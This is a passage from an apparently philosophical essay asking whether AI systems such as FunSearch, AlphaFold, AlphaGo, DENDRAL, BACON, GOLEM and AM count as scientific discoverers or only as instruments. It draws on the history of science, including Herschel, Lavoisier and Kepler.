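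Under the principle, a finder can also show competence by explaining why a finding matters. Duede and Friedman object that when a language model gives reasons, nobody can know that they are its own reasons. But this part of the principle requires only a correct explanation of why the result matters, which an opaque model could give.

Their main counterexample to both principles is Bell Burnell. She is a weak counterexample to the competence principle because she was an expert in her instrument. Against the meta-reflection principle, they say her only reflective insight may have been that she didn't know what to think. But that is an insight into the limits of her competence, and it led her to collect more data.

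Duede and Friedman do think the capacities are useful. Requiring scientists to explain why a finding matters before others spend time on it filters out a lot of worthless claims. A laboratory whose machines produce findings without explanations would need some other filter.

### Insight that transfers to new problems

Some philosophers think a discoverer needs general knowledge that carries over from one problem to another. In *Insightful artificial intelligence*, Halina (2021) asks whether AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, has insight by the standards psychologists apply to animals. In one experiment she describes, a raven sat on a perch with food hanging below it on a long string. After a few pecks at the string, the bird pulled up a length, stood on it, reached down for the next, and repeated this without a mistake until it had the food.

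Researchers explain such behaviour by saying that the animal can run through a series of actions in its head before trying them, and that it understands general properties of objects, such as weight and rigidity, well enough to use them in new ways.

Halina argues that AlphaGo has something like the first ability. One of its networks suggests promising moves, and another estimates the chance of winning from a given position. Before each move, the program plays out many possible continuations. It concentrates on those that look good but also tries some it has explored less, and then makes the move it has examined most often. It can therefore reject a bad move without having lost a game by playing it.

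AlphaGo doesn't have a general understanding of Go. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corner points gets a scoring bonus. Human players can usually adapt to a change like this, but AlphaGo can't, because its inputs and training fit one board and one set of rules.

Duede and Friedman reply that later systems, such as AlphaZero, are more general. Halina's paper had already dealt with this. The AlphaZero algorithm can learn chess, shogi or Go, but it has to train separately for each and transfers nothing between games. Large language models, which Duede and Friedman also mention, are a better example because a single model can answer questions in many fields without retraining.

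Halina leaves open how insight relates to scientific discovery, and part of her paper supports the other side. Go players had a proverb that the second line of the board is the route to defeat. AlphaGo played there repeatedly and won, and experts changed their ideas about the game. Halina counts this as transformational creativity, which means changing how people conceive of a problem, not just finding a new answer within it. If a program can do that for Go without general understanding, it isn't obvious why a scientific discovery should require more.

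### Gaps in knowledge, and the case of FunSearch

Duede and Friedman propose that a discoverer is anyone or anything whose work reveals or bridges a gap in knowledge. Revealing a gap means bringing out something that existing knowledge can't accommodate, and bridging one means solving a problem that people had already defined. The discovery of *Tiktaalik*, for example, bridged a gap between fish and land animals. On this view, the farmers who exposed the clay figures did neither, because they exposed them by accident and archaeologists did the rest.

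Their main real example is FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that found a new rule for bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, the items arrive one at a time and the packer has to place each one without knowing what comes next.

Two common, simple rules are first-fit, which puts the item in the first bin with enough room, and best-fit, which puts it where it will leave the least space. Suppose each bin holds 10 and the items are 5, 7, 3 and 5, in that order. Both rules put the first 5 in bin 1 and the 7 in bin 2. First-fit then puts the 3 in bin 1, so neither bin has room for the last 5, which needs a third bin. Best-fit puts the 3 in bin 2, which fills it, and the last 5 fills bin 1.

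FunSearch looks for better rules as follows:

1. People write a program that packs items one by one, with a blank where the rule should go. The rule has to take an item and the space left in each bin, and give every bin a score.
2. A language model that has had extra training on computer code, but not on mathematics in particular, writes a rule to fill the blank.
3. The program uses the rule to pack a set of test items, putting each one in the bin with the highest score.
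4. An evaluator, which people also wrote, checks that no bin is too full and counts the bins. Its score is minus that number, so a rule that uses 41 bins scores −41 and beats one that scores −43.
5. Rules that work go into a database, and the system discards those that crash or overfill a bin.
6. The system picks some high-scoring rules at random and gives them to the language model as examples to improve on. The process then repeats from step 2.

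After about a million rounds, this produced a rule that nobody had considered before. It gives each bin with enough room a score S. Then it takes the bin that best-fit would choose and changes that bin's score to

S × s − (r − s)⁴

where s is the size of the item and r is the space left in the bin. The item goes into whichever bin now has the highest score.

Suppose the smallest items have size 20, and one arrives when bin A has 35 left and a score of 475, while bin B has 60 left and a score of −1,400. Best-fit would put the item in A, leaving a gap of 15, which is too small for any later item. The new rule changes A's score to 475 × 20 − 15⁴, or −41,125. This is lower than B's score, so the item goes into B and both bins can still take another item. If A had 25 left and a score of 875, its new score would be 875 × 20 − 5⁴, or 16,875, and the item would go into A, wasting only 5. The penalty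 is the fourth power of the gap, so it grows quickly as the gap widens.

Duede and Friedman say the AI system discovered this rule. Mathematicians knew there must be better rules than the usual ones but didn't know what they were. The system found one without any general mathematical competence or awareness of its own abilities.

However, people chose the problem, decided that the answer would be a scoring rule, wrote the packing program and the evaluator, and designed the procedure for choosing examples. The language model wrote the candidate rules. Once the search was running, each round's results shaped the next without human intervention. This puts FunSearch at about Level 3 on King's scale, with software tests in place of laboratory experiments.

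A defender of the capacity view can therefore say that the researchers discovered the rule by using FunSearch. Bergamaschi Ganapini's principles apply to groups as well as individuals, and this group had the competence to build a search and to recognise a good result. Duede and Friedman overlook this answer when they say that, on the capacity view, it would be as if the rule "simply appeared". They also argue that the researchers couldn't have found the rule without FunSearch. But Galileo couldn't have seen Jupiter's moons without a telescope, and nobody credits the telescope with discovering them. For their view to work, Duede and Friedman need to identify a relevant difference between FunSearch and a telescope.

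### Calculators, PCR and the claim about speed

They try to draw this line by comparing FunSearch with a calculator and with PCR (the polymerase chain reaction), a technique for copying DNA. PCR heats a DNA molecule until its two strands separate, then cools it so that short pieces of DNA called primers attach to each strand. Starting from the primer, an enzyme builds a new partner for each strand. Each cycle doubles the number of copies, so 30 cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion (2³⁰). A biologist can then detect DNA that was previously too scarce.

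Calculators and PCR both produce results that nobody knew. Duede and Friedman say these tools still aren't discoverers, because they only speed up the search for solutions that people could already reach "in principle". But they think FunSearch worked out something that people couldn't.

This depends on what "in principle" means. If it means "given unlimited time", people could have found the bin-packing rule without FunSearch. The rule is short, so a mathematician could write down every short formula in turn and test each one by hand, though at ten hours per formula, a million formulas would take more than a thousand years of continuous work. If it means "in practice", people can't calculate the trillionth digit of π either, so by that standard a computer that does so ought to count as a discoverer.

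Duede and Friedman say that online bin packing is more than a matter of heavy computation, because the packer can't see the items still to come. That limit applies when someone uses a packing rule. But FunSearch was searching for the rule, and its evaluator had complete lists of test items.

Protein structures create a further difficulty for Duede and Friedman's standard. X-ray crystallography can establish a protein's structure from the way its crystals scatter X-rays, though this may take months or years. By their standard, AlphaFold has only saved time if crystallographers could also have found the structure it predicts, but the same program running in the same way has made a discovery if the protein won't form usable crystals and no other method works. Whether AlphaFold is a discoverer would then depend on whether the protein crystallizes, and could change when someone improved a laboratory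 technique.

Duede and Friedman avoid this problem by imagining a future AlphaFold that predicts structures beyond the reach of current methods. One of these, P2, leads to a cure for hair loss. They argue that it would be natural to speak of "the discovery of P2" and odd to deny that there had been one. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the discoverer was AlphaFold or the company that ran it and made the drug.

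A piece in Social Science Space (2026) goes to the other extreme, claiming that AlphaFold gives no new knowledge on its own and only makes analysing existing information more efficient. But deriving something from existing information can produce new knowledge, as a mathematical proof does when it establishes a theorem nobody had known to be true. Biologists likewise learn something new from a correct prediction of an unmeasured protein's structure, even if they need further evidence before they can rely on it.

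Instruments that reveal anomalies are also hard to fit into Duede and Friedman's account. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen noticed a fluorescent screen glowing near an electrical tube he had covered with black cardboard. The glow revealed a gap in what physicists knew and led to the discovery of X-rays, but nobody says that the screen discovered them. Duede and Friedman could reply that the screen only lit up, while Röntgen investigated the glow. They say something similar about Bell Burnell, who responded to the odd signal by gathering more data.

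But a simple device can also gather more data. A few lines of code could make a light sensor repeat a measurement whenever the reading is unusually high, and save the result if the high reading recurs. Such a device could reveal an anomaly and follow it up. Either it can be a discoverer, or a discoverer must also recognise that the reading conflicts with what people know. Recognising that takes some knowledge of the field, which is the sort of capacity that Duede and Friedman wanted to avoid requiring.

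So the distinction between speeding up a search and making a discovery fails. A better, related distinction is whether people specify the steps that lead to an answer, as they do when they program a calculator, or only how to recognise a good answer, as FunSearch's developers did. AlphaFold belongs with FunSearch whether or not crystallography could have found the structure, because AlphaFold's developers could check predictions against known structures but didn't write down a method for producing those predictions. This is a real difference between two ways of using a computer, but it doesn't single out anything like a scientist, because a program that tried formulas at random and kept the best one would also be classed with FunSearch.

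### Standing in a scientific community

Duede and Friedman report another objection they heard from scientists and people who study science. To make a discovery, someone may need the standing to present it to the relevant community. This could mean a reputation for trustworthiness, the right institutional position, or taking part in the practice of giving reasons and answering questions about them. If AI systems lack this standing, then on this view the researchers who built FunSearch discovered the rule, whatever the system did.

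In one reply, Duede and Friedman use the case of Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who found that hand-washing reduced deaths from fever in maternity wards. Other doctors rejected his work. Duede and Friedman imagine someone like him who was completely outside the scientific community, and they argue that this person could still make a discovery even if everyone dismissed it.

The example of Semmelweis shows that a discoverer doesn't need standing in the community at the time. But the community may still matter, because people now call Semmelweis a discoverer after later doctors accepted that he was right.

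In their other, more conciliatory reply, they grant that current AI systems would usually fail a requirement of standing, but ask why people should keep withholding standing from systems that make important contributions. They see the barrier as a social convention that could change.

This works if standing is like membership of a society, which other members can grant. But if standing requires the ability to answer for a claim, a community can't give a program that ability by changing a rule. It could list the program as a paper's author, but the program still couldn't take the blame if the paper were wrong.

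### How communities assign credit afterwards

Historians have found that it can be hard to say who made even a famous discovery. *Scientific Discoveries and the End of Natural Philosophy* (Schaffer, 1986) argues that communities apply the label "discovery" in retrospect. One of its cases is Uranus, which William Herschel recorded on 13 March 1781 as a possible comet. The astronomer Lemonnier had recorded it six times in January 1769 and taken it for a star.

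Herschel went on calling Uranus a comet until the spring of 1782. He thought it was approaching the Earth, when it was moving away and was further off than Saturn. Nevil Maskelyne had used the word "planet" in April 1781, but in November he still wasn't sure it was one. Herschel wasn't the first person to see Uranus, so he has no claim if discovery means seeing it first, and he was late if discovery requires knowing what the object was. Schaffer concludes that no general rule identifies Herschel as the discoverer, and that historians have to look at how astronomers of the time came to agree that he was.

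The discovery of oxygen shows how people can also redescribe a gap after the event. In April 1775, Antoine Lavoisier told the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris about a gas he had made by heating a red compound of mercury. He called it "the air itself entire". Ten months later, he still used Joseph Priestley's name for it, dephlogisticated air, in his notebook. (Many chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston.) Lavoisier did not publish an account that placed his discovery in the spring of 1775 until 1783. In Schaffer's view, he had by then turned the behaviour of the mercury compound into an anomaly that his earlier work could be said to have explained.

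Schaffer takes up the sociologist Augustine Brannigan's argument that defining discoverers as people who notice anomalies is circular, because often the only reason to think someone noticed an anomaly is that they later became known as the discoverer. This is a problem for Duede and Friedman's idea of revealing a gap, and they concede that what counts as a genuine gap depends partly on people's theoretical interests. Bridging a gap is less vulnerable to this problem when people have defined success beforehand. For example, FunSearch's evaluator counted bins the same way before and after the new rule appeared.

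Lynch and Coulter, in *Discovery and discovering work in the sciences*, explain why looking more closely at the discoverer's mind may not help. They compare "discover" with "win". Someone can watch a runner run, but whether the runner has won also depends on the other runners and the judges. James Watson and Francis Crick once felt certain that DNA had three strands and built a model of it, but Rosalind Franklin quickly found serious mistakes. They later felt certain about a model with two strands, which was correct, so their feeling of discovery was no guide to which model was right.

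Lynch and Coulter say that a human community must ratify a machine's novel findings too. This doesn't exclude machines from making discoveries. Astronomers credited Herschel with finding a planet that he had taken for a comet, so mathematicians could decide to credit FunSearch with a discovery even though it doesn't know what a bin is. But if credit depends on such a decision, it isn't good evidence that the program differs in kind from an instrument. The decision may also reflect what people want to promote. According to Schaffer, accepting Herschel's discovery meant endorsing his unusual way of searching the sky at high magnification. Crediting FunSearch could similarly be a way to recommend such programs to other researchers.

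A community's decision about credit doesn't change the facts. Communities chose whether to credit Herschel, but Uranus would have orbited the Sun either way, and no amount of credit would make a bad packing rule use fewer bins.

### Microscope, source of inspiration or agent of understanding

The physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues ask how AI can help people understand the world, which avoids having to decide who deserves credit. In a 2022 paper, they distinguished three roles:

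- As a computational microscope, AI gives scientists information about a system that they couldn't easily get by experiment. The scientists then have to make sense of it.
- As a source of inspiration, AI produces surprising results or ideas, from which scientists develop new understanding.
- As an agent of understanding, AI gains new scientific understanding itself and can pass it on to people.

An AI system used as a "computational microscope" does the job of an instrument. Instruments can also inspire ideas, as when Röntgen thought to look for a new kind of ray after he saw a screen glow. Only an AI system that was an "agent of understanding" would do something that no instrument does.

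Krenn's own work on experiment design shows how the first two roles differ from the third, because a program provided the inspiration and people supplied the understanding. Krenn and Champion (2026) recount in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that a design from one of his group's programs led in 2017 to a new way of entangling photons, which means linking particles of light so that their measured properties are correlated in ways that ordinary physics can't explain. People usually need weeks to understand such a design, but in this case the researchers found a principle they could apply elsewhere.

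More recently, a program designed over a dozen detectors for gravitational waves (ripples in space and time) that should, according to calculations, be more sensitive than existing designs. Researchers could check the calculations, but after half a year of study they still couldn't see the general idea that made the designs work. Nobody yet understands it, including, as far as anyone can tell, the program. On Duede and Friedman's view, this could still be a discovery because it bridges a gap that physicists had defined.

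To test for understanding, Krenn and his colleagues start from an account by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, in which scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. For instance, someone who understands gas pressure can say without an equation that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside. This ability is hard to test directly in a computer, which may be calculating even when its answer contains no numbers.

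The 2022 paper therefore proposes testing understanding through teaching. A person or an AI system explains a theory to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately about various situations. If the referee can't tell the teacher from the student by the quality of their explanations, and the explanations aren't trivial, the teacher counts as understanding the theory. The test resembles Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a person's. Krenn and Champion acknowledge that the test is too slow to use on a large scale.

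The test doesn't require anyone to inspect how the system works internally, so an opaque system could pass. The referee questions the teacher as well as the student and can choose situations that the lessons didn't cover, which makes the test different from asking whether a student has learned from a good book. But a system might pass with a theory it learned from textbooks. To be an agent of understanding in the sense of the 2022 paper, it would have to teach something that people didn't already understand, such as why the new gravitational-wave detectors work.

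## Historical studies of early discovery programs

In 1843 Ada Lovelace denied that a computing machine could give people anything that nobody had put into it. She was writing about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In her notes, reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". A system that could teach physicists why the new gravitational-wave detectors work would give them something that nobody had put into it.

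Lovelace thought people had to know only the series of operations, not the result. She expected the engine to produce numbers that people could not practically calculate by hand, and gave the Moon's orbit as an example. Astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients for the disturbances in it, but their values agreed exactly for only 101, and for fourteen they disagreed even about the sign. Lovelace also thought the engine would affect science indirectly, because people would have to rearrange mathematics to suit it and would then see the subject differently.

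In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied to the claim that a machine can never surprise anyone, a version of a remark by Ada Lovelace. He said machines often surprised him, mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do, or hadn't worked it out at all. He thought the claim relied on the false assumption that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

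Surprise is a low standard for distinguishing a machine from an instrument, since a thermometer can surprise a nurse. Turing expected critics to say that his surprise at a machine was due to his own mind. He answered that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine. His answer applies equally to books, so it doesn't show that a machine is different in kind from an instrument.

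Turing gives a better reply near the end of the paper, where he writes that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". If so, nobody knows the series of operations, which Lovelace said people must know. Turing had made only a few small experiments with such a machine, but his description fits the training of a deep-learning model well.

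Turing also separated errors of functioning from errors of conclusion. An error of functioning is a fault in the machinery, like a crack in a thermometer's bulb. An error of conclusion is a false statement from a machine that is working properly, and Turing expected any machine that reasons by induction to make some of these errors. Someone who relies on a program's scientific conclusions therefore has to check the conclusions themselves, as well as whether the program runs as designed.

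### DENDRAL and the mass spectrometer

In *DENDRAL* (1993), Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues trace their program to NASA's plans to look for life on Mars, which included sending a mass spectrometer. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who was involved in those plans, wanted a way to identify compounds that no library listed. In 1965 he suggested the problem to Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist looking for a scientific task on which to study how people form hypotheses.

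A mass spectrometer fires electrons at a sample to break up its molecules, then uses electric and magnetic fields to sort the charged fragments by mass. The resulting mass spectrum lists the fragments' masses and how common each one is. A chemist has to work out which molecule would have broken up that way.

Acetone and propanal, which both have the formula C₃H₆O, show how the inference works. Each has a chain of three carbons, with the oxygen attached to the middle carbon in acetone and to an end carbon in propanal. Both have a mass of 58, from three carbons at 12, six hydrogens at 1 and an oxygen at 16. If one bond between carbons breaks, acetone can only split into a CH₃ group of mass 15 and a piece of mass 43. Propanal can split into pieces of those masses or into two pieces of mass 29. A strong peak at 29 therefore points to propanal.

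A larger formula may have hundreds or thousands of possible structures. Chemists also can't simply calculate backwards from the spectrum, because the theory of the instrument runs from a molecule to its fragments. DENDRAL got round this by searching:

1. In the planning stage, rules taken from chemists turn features of the spectrum into constraints. A certain set of peaks may mean, for example, that the molecule must contain a certain group of atoms.
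2. The generator lists every arrangement of the atoms that obeys the rules of chemical bonding and the constraints, and lists each one exactly once.
3. In the testing stage, further rules predict how each candidate would break up. The program compares the predicted spectra with the real one and ranks the candidates by how well they match.

Lindsay and his colleagues reproduce a session in which a chemist uses the generator alone. The chemist enters the formula C₁₂H₁₄O and what other evidence has shown about the compound, for instance that it contains a five-membered ring with an oxygen attached and has no CH₃ groups. The program first treats some groups of atoms as single blocks and finds 18 arrangements. Filling in one kind of block gives 29, and filling in the rest gives 47 complete structures. The chemist needs more evidence to choose among them.

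DENDRAL's rules came out of long conversations with chemists. When the team showed an early version to Carl Djerassi, a leading authority on mass spectrometry, he saw "how stupid the program was", but also that it ran. Chemists from his laboratory then worked almost daily with Bruce Buchanan, who had to find out what they knew that the program lacked, much of which had never been written down. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Computers, Artificial Intelligence, and Expert Systems in Biomedical Research*, DENDRAL eventually worked faster than an expert and about as accurately, but after more than a decade it could still analyse only certain groups of compounds.

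DENDRAL's output is very close to an instrument's read-out. The spectrum is an indication, like the height of the mercury in a thermometer, and the structure is the measurement outcome. People chose the sample, the question and the form of the answer, which is always a diagram of atoms and bonds. DENDRAL often listed several possible structures instead of one, but a thermometer reading also stands for a range of possible temperatures.

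DENDRAL differed from an ordinary instrument in degree. It needed far more assumptions to get from indication to outcome than the thermometer, which needed one formula, and some of those assumptions were experts' rules of thumb. But a chemist could examine them. Lederberg's colleagues had proved that the method of generating structures misses none, so a structure could be absent from the list only because a stated constraint excluded it. People could trust DENDRAL for the same reason they could trust a simulation, because they knew the principles it used and the cases those principles covered.

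A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, is harder to classify. It inferred new rules for interpreting spectra from those of compounds with known structures. King counts it among the first important machine-learning systems. Like a deep-learning model, it learned from examples, but chemists could read the rules it produced. This suggests that the change Duede describes in the grounds for trust comes from opacity, not from learning itself.

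### BACON and Kepler's third law

From 1978 to 1990, Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Herbert Simon developed BACON, a series of programs that look for laws in tables of numbers. They chose famous laws as targets, to show that discovery is a kind of problem-solving that a machine can do. Alai, in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, lists the heuristics, or rules of thumb, of the first version:

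- If a quantity has the same value in every row, assume it is constant.
- If two quantities are linearly related in every row, assume the relation always holds.
- If one quantity rises as another falls, multiply them and see whether the product is constant.
- If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other and see whether the ratio is constant.

Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to go round, P. It says that D³/P² is the same for every planet. The first version of BACON worked on three imaginary planets:

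| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so the program divides them to get D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies these two to get D³/P². The result is 1 in every row, so the program takes this as its law.

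The heuristics leave some choice. After the second step, for instance, D and D²/P rise together, so the program could divide D by D²/P, but that gives P/D, which is only the inverse of the first ratio. To find the law, the program therefore also needs a way to avoid such detours.

People had supplied four things before the program started:

- **The two variables.** Nobody asked BACON to choose distance and period from a list that also included brightness, colour and number of moons. Distance from the Sun is itself an obvious thing to tabulate only for someone who already thinks the planets go round it.
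- **Clean data.** Langley and his colleagues said openly that the numbers "were contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly".
- **The heuristics.** The program multiplies and divides because its authors expected laws to take the form of constant products and ratios.
- **The recognition of a law.** BACON stops when a column is constant. People knew that this column was Kepler's law and that it mattered.

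Heeffer's *Models of Scientific Discovery* illustrates why recognition is a separate contribution. In the eighteenth century, astronomers noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun, with Earth's as 1, are close to 0.4 + 0.3k, where k is 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The formula works well as far as Uranus, if the dwarf planet Ceres is included to fill a gap, but fails badly for Neptune. A program that looks only for patterns in the numbers has no basis for distinguishing this formula from a law.

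Heeffer also points out that a different formula fits the three imaginary planets perfectly:

P = 11D²/60 + 17D/12 − 6/10

Heeffer calls the quadratic formula simpler than Kepler's law and suspects that BACON missed it because its designers had set up the rules to find Kepler's. That seems unfair. A quadratic formula has three adjustable numbers, so it can always be made to fit three points like these, and a perfect fit means little. The same few heuristics also led BACON to Boyle's law for gases and Galileo's law of uniform acceleration, as Alai notes, so they weren't made only to find Kepler's law. But Heeffer is right that the data don't show which formula is correct. A fourth planet at D = 16 would, since Kepler's law gives it a period of 64 and the quadratic gives 69, but BACON had no way to look for one.

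A later version, BACON.3, worked with realistic figures for the six planets Kepler knew. Instead of the period, it used a slope, s, which appears to be the number of degrees a planet moves round the Sun in a day, since Earth's value is 0.986, or about 360/365. D³s² is about 0.97 for each planet, apart from rounding. The data were no longer perfect, but people had still prepared them, because nobody on Earth can directly measure a planet's angle at the Sun.

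### The argument between Slezak and Collins

In 1989 the journal *Social Studies of Science* published a debate about what BACON had shown. The philosopher Peter Slezak argued that the program refuted the sociology of scientific knowledge, a field that explains scientists' beliefs, including the true ones, by social causes such as interests and institutions. Slezak reasoned that a computer has no interests and belongs to no institution, so if it can find Kepler's law from the data, the law's discovery can't depend on social causes.

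The sociologist Harry Collins replied with a thought experiment, which Weinman quotes at length in *Computational Creativity*. In it, BACON is alone on a desert island with a wave-powered generator. It can't do experiments, so someone has to send it the data it requests. It might request data on the charge on oil drops, or the sensitivity of plants to human emotion, and scientists have sometimes disagreed about which such measurements to believe. If the senders supply only the accepted figures, they have largely determined the result in advance. If they supply every version, BACON may arrive at interpretations that scientists rejected.

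Collins said he presumed that the real BACON received data filtered in this way. The three imaginary planets support this for the first version. Alai describes a clearer case, STAHL, a program from the same group that infers what substances consist of. If x and y react to produce z, STAHL concludes that z consists of x and y. When people described reactions as the phlogiston chemists had, with burning charcoal releasing phlogiston and leaving ash, STAHL concluded that charcoal consists of phlogiston and ash. When they described the reactions in terms of oxygen, it gave the modern compositions. The program applied the same rules both times, so its conclusions depended on which theory people had used to describe the reactions.

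STAHL ran into trouble with phlogiston. Given reactions that Joseph Priestley carried out in 1773, it produced the conclusion that mercury was a component of itself. The phlogiston chemists had met similar problems and changed their theory. So the input didn't determine everything people would learn from running the program. Turing had made a similar point about consequences that nobody has worked out.

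Even with better data, Slezak's conclusion wouldn't follow. If a machine can get from a table of data to a law without social influences, such influences aren't necessary for that step. They may still have played a part in how Kepler found his laws and in how the table was produced.

Collins's reply also has a limit, because it applies to human scientists. A human mathematician alone on the island would need someone to send data and would face the same conflicting versions. So although the thought experiment is good evidence that science depends on a community, it does little to show that BACON differs from a scientist.

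### What Kepler had in front of him

Langley and his colleagues also claimed that BACON helped to explain how people had made the original discoveries. Heeffer checked this against the historical record. For Kepler's third law, he found that the distances in BACON.3 were close to Kepler's. Saturn's distance, for example, was 9.539 in the program and 9.510 in Kepler's figures of 1618. Heeffer also objected that Kepler's book has no table of slopes. This is a small point, since Kepler knew the periods and could have calculated each slope by dividing 360 by the period in days.

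The timing of Kepler's work is a bigger difficulty for BACON as a model of discovery. Kepler had the data he needed for seventeen years before the law came to him, by his own account on 8 March 1618. He tested it, rejected it because of a calculation mistake, and returned to it on 15 May. Throughout his career he looked for proportions in geometry and music and compared them with observations. In 1599, for example, he calculated the sizes of the orbits from musical ratios and got 4.745 for Jupiter, while the observed figure he was using was 5.246.

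Heeffer concludes that generalising from data "not at all fits" Kepler's discovery. This conclusion is too strong, because he also says that nobody knows exactly how Kepler arrived at the idea. The record makes it likely that Kepler started with a proportion and tested it, but it doesn't rule out that he tried different powers of D and P at some stage, as BACON did.

Heeffer's other case, the law of refraction, is worse for BACON. When light passes from air into water, it bends so that the sine of its angle in air divided by the sine of its angle in water is always about 1.33, with both angles measured from the perpendicular. BACON.4 found a constant ratio of this kind, but its developers had told it to examine sines, which was the hard part. The input also includes measurements in a vacuum, which nobody could have made when the law was discovered. In the table as Heeffer reproduces it, three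 of the sines are greater than 1, which is impossible for any angle.

Ptolemy's tables were the main authority on refraction for many centuries. As the angle in air goes from 10° to 80° in 10° steps, his angles in water are 8°, 15.5°, 22.5°, 29°, 35°, 40.5°, 45.5° and 50°. Each increase is exactly half a degree smaller than the one before it, a pattern that real measurements would be unlikely to produce. Heeffer attributes it to an old practice in astronomy of constructing tables with steadily shrinking steps. A quadratic formula fits all eight values exactly, while the sine law gives about 48° instead of 50° for the last. A program looking for the best-fitting formula would therefore have found the pattern that someone had imposed on the data.

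Kepler used a nearly identical table by the medieval writer Witelo. He noticed the regular steps and concluded that Witelo had adjusted the measurements to make them orderly. To see this, he had to know how people make tables and how rough such measurements usually are. This insight didn't lead him to the law, though. He drew a diagram of the light rays and tried eleven ratios between lengths in it, but none was right. Heeffer has built a model that generates ratios like Kepler's, and he thinks computers can represent discovery well if they propose hypotheses and test them.

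So BACON is a poor history of these discoveries. King values it instead for breaking part of the work of finding a law into explicit steps a machine could carry out. Nothing in the historical record counts against that, and Heeffer himself accepts that BACON can find laws in the data people give it.

### GOLEM's protein rules

The philosopher Donald Gillies contrasted BACON, which only repeated old discoveries, with programs that found something new. His reasoning was that programmers could not have built in an answer that nobody knew. Alai reports that one of Gillies's examples of a program that found something new was GOLEM, which in 1991 produced rules for predicting parts of a protein's structure from the order of its amino acids.

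One of these rules predicts that an amino acid will belong to an α-helix, a stretch where the chain coils like a spring, if seven conditions are met. The conditions cover the amino acid itself and its neighbours from two places before it to four places after. For example, the amino acid two places before must not be proline. The one in question must be large and must not be lysine or aromatic (aromatic amino acids contain a particular kind of ring). The one four places after must tend to avoid water and must not be lysine.

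Gillies called such rules new laws of nature. Alai doubts this because the rules are very narrow, fail in about 20% of cases, and may describe statistical correlations without a causal relationship. In his view, GOLEM found links among things people could already observe, but not a theory that explains those links by something unobserved, as atomic theory explains the proportions in which substances combine.

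Not all of these reasons are equally good. Kepler's third law isn't exactly true either, because it ignores the planets' own masses. But the correction is only about 0.1% of P² for Jupiter, so a failure in one case out of five is much more serious. The doubt about causes is a weaker reason, because it would have applied to Kepler's law in 1619 as well. Kepler offered no justification for it, and it fitted into a wider theory only when Newton explained it by gravitation, yet people still say that Kepler discovered a law. GOLEM's rules may also have a deeper explanation that nobody has found, though their narrowness makes this seem unlikely.

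GOLEM's rules were new, whether or not they count as laws, and they applied to proteins that weren't in its data. A thermometer reading describes one patient, while a rule that covers unseen cases is closer to what a scientist publishes. But anyone can also get such a rule by drawing a line through points on a graph. People supplied both GOLEM's problem and the proteins with known structures from which it learned. If a program can produce new generalisations under those conditions, novelty alone doesn't make it different in kind from an instrument.

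### AM and its missing explanation

Douglas Lenat's AM, from the 1970s, started with about a hundred elementary concepts, such as sets, rather than a table of measurements. It also had some 250 heuristics for altering concepts, finding examples of them and judging which were interesting. It kept a list of possible tasks and did the most promising first. Lenat reported that it arrived at numbers, multiplication and prime numbers, and at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

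If this account is right, AM produced some of its own variables, and people supplied much less of the answer than they did for BACON. King says programs like AM took on a central challenge that remains unsolved, which is to invent concepts that their designers didn't specify.

In 1984, Ritchie and Hanna reported that the published account of AM didn't match the program's code. Readers therefore couldn't tell from Lenat's description how much of AM's output came from its general heuristics and how much came from other parts of the program. AM may still have reached prime numbers, but its output was evidence about the heuristics only if they had produced it.

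Lenat and John Seely Brown published their own explanation that year. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the programming language LISP and created new ones by editing them. LISP suits mathematics so well that a small edit often produces something meaningful. For example, a program can test whether two lists are the same by comparing their first items and then repeating the test on the remaining items. If the comparison of first items is removed, the program only tests whether the lists are the same length, which is close to the idea of number. LISP therefore already contained part of what AM found, although no one had deliberately put it there and it wouldn't have appeared in a list of AM's starting concepts.

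### Applying the method to later systems

Critics could trace BACON's results to its inputs because the inputs were so brief. The data for the imaginary planets take up three lines, and the heuristics fit in a short list. AM was harder to trace, because critics had to compare its description with the code to find that the description was wrong. A large language model has learned from a vast amount of text that mentions Kepler's law in many places. If it states the law, nobody can list what people supplied, as they could for BACON, and showing it a table of planets would be a poor test of whether it can find laws.

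*Beloften en teleurstellingen van artificiële intelligentie voor wetenschappelijke ontdekkingen* (2021), a Dutch article on the promises and disappointments of AI for scientific discovery, uses BACON's limitations to argue for more realistic expectations of deep learning. The comparison is useful because it prompts readers to ask of any system who chose the variables, who cleaned the data and who recognised the result as important. But the answers for BACON don't carry over to other systems. FunSearch's developers supplied a way to recognise a good packing rule, but they couldn't have supplied the rule itself because they didn't know it.

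Collins's point that BACON can't do experiments also doesn't apply to every program. Adam, the first robot scientist, grew yeast and measured it, so its data didn't come from a table someone made up to fit a known law. People may still have supplied much of what Adam needed to reach its conclusions, but finding out how much would require studying Adam's own inputs and experiments.

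## Laboratory demonstrations: machines that choose and run physical experiments

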